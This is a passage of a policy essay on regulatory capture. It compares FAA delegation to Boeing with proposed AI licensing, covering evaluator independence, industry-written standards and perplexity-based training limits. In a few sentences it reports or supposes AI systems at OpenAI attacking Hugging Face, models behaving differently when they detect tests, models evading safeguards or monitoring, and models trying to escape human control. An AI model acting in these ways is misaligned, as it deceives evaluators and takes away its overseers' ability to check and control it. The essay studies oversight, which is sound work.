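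One dispute concerned the risk that fragments from a broken engine would cut the MAX's rudder cables. In 1989, engine fragments severed control lines on a DC-10, and 112 people died when it crash-landed in Iowa. When the FAA reviewed the previous generation of 737s in 1997, it warned Boeing that it would look at the cables again if the plane got new engines. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to endorse this. An expert panel and a review board then concluded that the proposal did not meet the regulations, bringing the number of FAA officials opposed to it to at least 18. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and the approval stood.

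Another dispute concerned the copper foil that helped protect fuel in the wings of the 787 Dreamliner from lightning. Boeing decided in 2018 that the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

One FAA official thought Boeing had gamed the system by finishing wings before the agency ruled, so that a refusal would have meant scrapping them and delaying deliveries. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators that manufacturers could build whatever they wanted at their own financial risk, as long as they delivered only what the FAA had approved.

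Neither the cables nor the foil played a part in the MAX crashes, and managers have the right to overrule specialists. But the specialists had been right before, about the 787's lithium batteries. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel while the agency was reviewing the plane. Managers left the decision to Boeing's designees, who approved the batteries without an enclosure. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded every 787 and then required a steel container.

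Designees were also under pressure inside Boeing. In a November 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's investigators that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

The FAA surveyed its own safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. Among respondents in the service that certifies aircraft, 56% thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the agency delegated work inappropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Boeing's survey is harder to dismiss because the company conducted it before either crash.

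### Reforms and the door-plug failure

The FAA had known for years that some designees were acting for the company. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 investigations, and the FAA required the two most senior people in Boeing's designee programme to stop advocating for the company. Boeing risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement, but its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. A later settlement of $1.21 million covered two cases of alleged undue pressure on designees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

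In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The act also gave the FAA approval over individual designees, protected their right to speak to the agency, increased the penalties for interfering with them, and restricted the delegation of new safety-critical features. If these rules had been in force in 2016, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA much more about MCAS.

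The act did not change who pays designees, but it required an independent review of the system. The resulting report, the FAA expert panel's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through designees' salaries and furlough rankings. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing.

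In 2019 the FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, the final approval each plane needs before delivery. It kept that power when it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and in 2022 it took over issuing the certificates for the 787 too. Boeing's designees continued to do other certification work.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board survived. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours and refused to let Boeing expand MAX production. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that these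 processes were not effective.

The door plug failure was a manufacturing error rather than a design approval error, so it is weak evidence about how the FAA certifies new features. But it does show the limits of taking back delegated authority. FAA inspectors had been issuing the final certificate for every new MAX for four years, but a final inspection could not reveal bolts missing behind a finished cabin wall.

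In September 2025 the FAA began to return this authority, with Boeing and the agency's inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The inspector general was still finding weaknesses the following April. After two bird strikes in 2023, investigators had raised concerns about an engine device on the MAX that could let smoke into the cockpit. The inspector general's audit found that the FAA had largely followed its policies but had not fully resolved several of these concerns, according to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026). AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that the simulators used for training did not reproduce the smoke.

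### How much of this was capture

FAA policy required the agency to review new and safety-critical designs itself, which provides the specific public interest that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. The agency departed from this policy when it delegated review of the MCAS documents. It is much harder to show that Boeing caused the departure by influencing officials.

Concealment explains more of the MCAS case than capture does. Boeing deliberately acted to reduce scrutiny, so a broad definition of capture might include its conduct. But most of the relevant officials did not know how powerful the software had become, and more independent officials with the same information might well have made the same decision. To decide differently, they would have needed a rule that forced Boeing to disclose more, and FAA offices that shared what they knew. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight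 Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general similarly blamed limits in the FAA's guidance and processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

A staff shortage partly explains the heavy delegation, but the industry had also asked for more of it. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with manufacturers to improve certification. Bahrami and a Boeing manager who worked on the designee programme co-led the resulting committee, and the FAA expanded delegation after receiving its advice. Bahrami left the following year for the manufacturers' trade association, and returned to the FAA in 2017 to run aviation safety. These events look more like capture than a staff shortage does, since a regulated company helped design its own supervision. But Congress had ordered the collaboration, and delegating routine work was a defensible way to use scarce engineers.

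The disputes over the rudder cables and the lightning foil fit the definition better, because managers knew of their specialists' objections and sided with Boeing anyway. In the foil case, the reversal also came just after Boeing appealed. But there is no proof of why the managers gave way. They may have wanted to please Boeing, or thought their engineers were too cautious. Much of the evidence comes from people who disagreed with the managers.

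Boeing's influence may have persisted after the crashes. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, concluded that the company had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests were part of the review of whether the MAX could fly again.

The two senior Republicans responsible for aviation in the House drew a milder conclusion from the inspector general's timeline, arguing in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that now needed to be re-examined. This is a fair objection to treating the crashes as proof of capture, but it does not rule capture out, because an industry can shape a process that officials follow faithfully. Capture probably influenced some FAA decisions about Boeing, while concealment and inadequate supervision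 did more to put a dangerous version of MCAS into service. Even on the House committee's account, this would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since passengers would hardly have been safer with no FAA.

### What would carry over to AI

An AI licensing authority would want to delegate for the same reasons as the FAA, but it could safely delegate less. Much of an airliner consists of parts that engineers have understood for decades. A new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so far less of the work would be familiar and low-risk.

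An AI developer could easily repeat the history of MCAS by describing a new ability as a small extension of an old one, or by changing a model's safeguards after the testers had finished. Company employees who did the authority's work would need a duty to report such changes and a way to do so without going through their managers. They might be bolder than Boeing's designees, because a capable AI researcher can easily find another job. But many would also own shares whose value depended on the approval.

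The timing of a decision would also matter. A developer that had already spent billions of dollars training a model could argue, as Boeing did about its finished wings, that a refusal would be ruinously wasteful. Reviewing the plan before training would weaken that argument, but the authority would then have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

Aviation also has two protections that AI lacks. The first is a settled standard for failure. Airliner designers generally have to show that a fault that would cause a crash should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An FAA engineer could therefore calculate that the MAX exceeded the acceptable risk by a factor of 13, and others could check the calculation. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, so an AI authority could relax its standard without leaving such clear evidence.

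The other protection is that crashes are visible and investigators publish what they find. Flight recorders showed that MCAS had forced down the nose of both aircraft, and other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did. If a model helped someone plan an attack, there might be no physical evidence of the model's role, and investigators would probably need the developer's own logs to discover it.

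## Dependence on developers for evidence about their models

Officials deciding whether to approve a new model would need to know what it can do, how the company trained it and what went wrong along the way. Most of this evidence starts out inside the company. Some expertise dependence (a regulator's reliance on the companies it regulates for knowledge, staff, tools or evidence) is therefore unavoidable, even if no developer tries to exploit it.

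### What a licensing decision needs

| What officials need | Who has it | What officials could do without the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including versions used only inside the company | The developer | Almost nothing before release |
| Records of training and of internal tests | The developer | Nothing |
| Computing power for repeated tests | Developers and cloud companies | Buy some, if the budget allows |
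| Test methods | Developers, universities, nonprofits and government testers | Develop their own |
| Incident reports | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Collect reports from victims and researchers |
| People who can interpret the results | Mostly developers, and a few nonprofits | Hire at government pay |

Training records matter because a test of the finished model can miss problems that arose earlier. In July 2026 autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught this problem. A model can also do harm inside the company long before its release, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Officials who received only the finished model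 would have to rely on the developer's account of everything that happened before.

Public testers have little money to reduce this dependence. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, twenty times CAISI's $10 million budget. Britain committed more than that budget in 2023, with £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, but this is still less than Anthropic's expected yearly average.

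### Too much information or too little

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. The companies don't have to lie, because officials may run out of time and rely on the company's own summary.

An AI developer could easily produce such a flood. If it submitted two million transcripts of test conversations, and the authority had ten people each reading 200 a day, they would need 1,000 working days, or about four years. Officials would probably use an AI model to search the transcripts instead, and the best one available might belong to the applicant.

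A company can also submit too little. For example, FAA engineers could not ask about Boeing's simulator test of MCAS because they did not know about it. Withholding is probably the greater danger with an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot study it independently.

The best data on what companies submit come from public comments on American AI policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and files they could not read as text, which left 2,664. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against comments they had marked up by hand.

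In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, which is evidence against the idea that businesses were overwhelming agencies with technical material. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, and because they often represent the same businesses, companies may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

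Tran and her colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference in how often different types of commenter did so. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities, although the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

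Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. However, they could not measure whether any citation influenced an agency, and other research they cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A licence application would also differ from a public consultation, because a university can answer a company's comment with its own research but can't contradict the company's account of a model it has never seen.

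### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators could give officials a second opinion. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Altman soon made a similar promise. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The companies were less willing to give up control over the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic could veto a whole report under its earlier terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under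 those terms, but Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require some redactions. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares three of the agreements, using details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

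| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Company's control over the report | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions, requests for delay, and no published results on internal-only models |
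| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | The conditions and limitations of its work | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees with complaints. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and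 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but argued that it falls short of what Altman promised. Both judgements seem right. Under the agreements, Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's overseers will see more than the public.

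METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because the report was about how AI speeds up AI research. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which evidence they affected, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. A licensing authority that relied on the published version would be in the same position, so it would need a legal right to the full report.

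The companies pay part of the cost of these evaluations, though METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic acknowledged, when announcing the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better.

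Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but the managers of its evaluation business might still hesitate to offend a client that is paying for an evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with developers. Developers also choose their own evaluators, which random assignment would prevent. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who work in its offices, though it can screen them only for problems such as security risks and conflicts of interest.

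### The dispute over METR

David Sacks doubts METR's independence because he considers it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erick Erickson repeated the charge in The Alpena News and predicted that a new agency would take its advice from nonprofits funded by Anthropic's investors, with METR as the evaluator. He named two investors who fund AI safety work, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

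The public record supports the link to Tallinn. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources, and Erickson reports that this fund directs Tallinn's giving. METR does not list Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, although the list is incomplete. The list includes many donors with no evident stake in Anthropic, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. Because it gives no amounts, an outsider can't tell how much METR depends on any one donor.

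METR's rules address money from the companies more directly than money from their investors. METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and it promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. But the companies give it significant free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its head, posting as elizabethbarnes, acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also wrote that METR competes with the labs for staff, so its researchers, like government testers, may later want a job at a company they have assessed.

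Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for financial auditors, and also considers METR too small. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so the six at Anthropic would be about a quarter of them if all six are technical.

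These ties could bias METR in either direction. Gyges fears that METR will be too weak to restrain Anthropic, but METR's findings offer some evidence against this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have left out the point about the threshold.

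The same finding does not rebut Sacks's theory that Anthropic benefits from alarm about AI. To test that theory, a researcher would have to check whether METR judges Anthropic's rivals more harshly on similar evidence. This comparison may become possible, because METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. So far, the public record confirms that METR has ties to an Anthropic investor and to lab employees, but it contains no evidence that these ties have changed METR's conclusions.

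### The powers to verify, compel and refuse

Supporters of licensing can reply that every safety regulator depends on companies for evidence. On this view, dependence does not become capture as long as the regulator can verify what a company submits, compel it to hand over any evidence it left out, and refuse approval if the evidence is inadequate.

The power to refuse a licence most improves the evidence. A drug company cannot market a medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the company has a strong reason to produce good evidence. The AI Now Institute considers this approval requirement critical to the agency's effectiveness. If a regulator instead has to prove danger before it can act, the company may gain from producing as little evidence as possible.

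The power to compel evidence helps when officials know what to ask for. They could demand training records or question engineers under oath, but a general request might bring them two million transcripts. A duty to report specific events, such as any test in which a model evaded its safeguards, would be harder to satisfy by handing over masses of documents. The authority could also bar people who falsify records from the industry, as the Food and Drug Administration can.

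Verification is the weakest of the three powers in AI, because full access does not guarantee an answer. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on various tests, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to do well on them. METR found that even the evidence Anthropic redacted often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. An authority in this position could refuse a licence but would struggle to defend the refusal in court, so it might approve models despite its doubts.

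The reply is therefore correct in principle, but it describes a regulator the United States does not have. CAISI can test models only with the developer's agreement, and it cannot demand evidence or block a release. Britain also set up its institute without statutory powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to provide nonpublic information, even for a general study, but it does not license models. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June relied on export controls, not a licensing power.

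Private evaluators have only the powers a company grants them by contract. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and tell the public if OpenAI declines, which puts some pressure on the company but does not give Transluce the evidence.

The European Commission comes closest to having all three powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so officials may have to gather evidence while people are already using it.

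## Standards written by the companies they bind

Even with full evidence, a licensing authority would need a standard to judge it by. In technical fields, companies often write much of that standard, and a government then gives it legal force.

### How a private standard becomes law

In the United States, private standards usually become binding through incorporation by reference. A private body, such as an engineering society, publishes a standard, and a federal agency names it in a regulation. Companies must then obey the standard as if its full text were in the regulation. The agency adopts one dated edition, so the private body cannot change the law just by revising its text. But the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical, so an AI agency would probably start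 from whatever private standards already existed.

The European Commission asks a standards body to fill in the technical details of an EU law. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means officials must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may show compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade officials that it complies. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance. The code does not create the same presumption, although the Commission has said it will focus on whether companies that sign the code follow it.

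California and New York let each developer write its own rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws make voluntary promises enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to stop at a low level of risk can be fined for exceeding that level, while a rival with a vaguer commitment may legally do the same.

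A political pledge could also become law. Leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and provides for audits as well as oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

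### Where companies can influence the text

A company can influence a standard by recruiting people to vote on it. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in a model code that many states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust law. The recruits far outnumbered the four-vote margin, so few cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's requirement that industry action caused the outcome.

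A few people can control a standards body's draft. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company's vice-president sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a question to the society about a competitor's safety device, and the chairman then wrote the society's reply. The company's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that the device violated the code.

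An AI company's most valuable contribution to a standard may be the measurement. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that AI companies could set default standards and metrics that fail to reflect the public interest. A standards committee that needs a metric will be tempted to use one that a developer already reports.

Drafting standards can take years of meetings. Large companies can assign paid staff to attend, but small charities often can't afford to. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies.

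### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act gave developers a privileged position before drafting of the code of practice began. Article 56 lets the Commission's AI Office invite developers of general-purpose models to help draw it up, whereas civil society groups and academics "may support the process".

However, the Commission appointed independent experts, not developers, to chair four working groups and write the drafts. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the three drafts published between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July. Developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs.

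Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. The Commission said it held them because developers were the code's main addressees, and it had promised to share minutes with the other participants. Developers' role as main addressees is a good reason to ask them what they can do and how much it would cost. But participants who read the minutes later can't challenge a doubtful cost claim while the chairs are still discussing it.

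The text changed in ways that some developers wanted. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks for signatories to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. The final code has four compulsory risk categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly addressed the protest.

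The chairs who drafted the code had a defensible reason to narrow the list, because discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. To show capture, an investigator would need to match the change to a company's request and find that the chairs lacked a good independent reason for it. The code also requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions, despite objections from developers, and Meta refused to sign it. Both facts count against a simple account of industry control.

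The code's most important choice is to let each signatory define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, subject to the code's requirements and the Commission's supervision. This may favour the leading developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, while a newcomer has to write one. The law allowed a more neutral alternative, in which the Commission could set common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate. The Commission would still have needed developers' evidence, and fixed risk levels might have become outdated quickly.

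### Who set the American thresholds

In the American case, a stronger claim of company control rests on weaker evidence. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, a post on a training company's website, repeats a TechTimes report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were helping to design the thresholds under Executive Order 14409. The post also describes the order as requiring companies to notify the government before release, although the order is voluntary.

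The White House order confirms that agencies would design the voluntary framework with developers and could share test results with them. But it leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, who must consult other officials. Officials may still have asked the companies for advice on the threshold, since the companies know a great deal about their models' hacking abilities.

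News reports show that companies saw the framework before the public did. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes a White House meeting on 4 August, called so that more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, could review a framework that had been under discussion for months. The White House confirmed that it would give the details only to the companies attending, and participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. The companies therefore had a chance to comment on rules that the public could not read, though this does not establish that five companies chose the threshold.

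Secrecy alone can favour these companies. A developer that knows how the review works can plan its release date and prepare the right evidence, while a start-up has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

Open-weight developers nevertheless got an important concession. Two people at the meeting said officials did not plan to test open-weight models for now, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the meeting eleven days after signing the letter against premature restrictions on these models. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but officials also wanted American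 open models to compete with Chinese ones, so they might have granted the exemption without the letter.

The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test. That does not justify keeping the whole framework secret. Officials could withhold the questions and still publish which models the framework covers, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it.

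A published threshold for training operations would be easier for outsiders to check, but it could favour some companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Depending on how officials count operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some of those models while covering a weaker one from a less efficient developer. Anthropic's legislative proposal uses a threshold ten times lower, which suggests that the company is not trying to keep its models out of the law.

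### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

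A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, its average loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is eᴸ. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions mean lower numbers, so the proposed limit would be a floor that developers could not go below without meeting the milestone.

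This measure is better than counting training operations because it also captures progress from better methods. Pachocki expected new and possibly transformative abilities once log-perplexity reached roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he did not know what they would be.

How each company divides text into tokens could decide which one reaches the limit first. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, so its average loss per token is 0.92. The other divides it into 1,700 tokens, so its average is 0.71. A rule that stops models with an average loss below 0.75 would stop only the second company.

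On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noting that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so an uncorrected measure would make its models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that the correction was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give the two companies in the example the same score. Taylor and McCoy had already developed a method of adjusting for tokens in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* and tried it on 19 models. The initial choice would have favoured OpenAI, but the company's willingness to correct it is evidence that it was not deliberately seeking an advantage.

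Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. His main complaint was that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It therefore misses gains from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

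oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives loss and capability figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

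Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the pace of the best open models. If closed models behaved similarly, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether they would, especially if developers put all their effort into other methods.

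A company could also make its model look worse at prediction than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch this crude trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and his colleagues still think a limit would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, but OpenAI's proposal did not name a third party to do so.

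It is unclear which company a corrected perplexity limit would favour. OpenAI gained a lot from reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved, with capability scores rising from 130 to 140 while their losses stayed nearly identical. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models on their charts in November, so each could work out privately how much a particular limit would disadvantage it.

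Both companies gave up something by publishing. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and he listed four weaknesses in his own proposal, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, praised OpenAI's openness and complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan proposed one in his reply a few days later, combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

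These measures cover more of the danger, but they give the company more control over the result. An outsider with the model and a fixed text can calculate perplexity, but to find out how much AI speeds up research, they need the company's internal records and an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that third parties monitor such figures. But Anthropic could still withhold the figures from the public, as it did with key evidence in METR's October assessment.

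More neutral measures already exist. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of model capabilities, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports how well public models performed on tasks relevant to AI research. Neither replaces access to unreleased models. A licensing authority could require companies to run an outside organisation's test on those models, and could itself calculate their perplexity on a secret set of texts that no developer had chosen.

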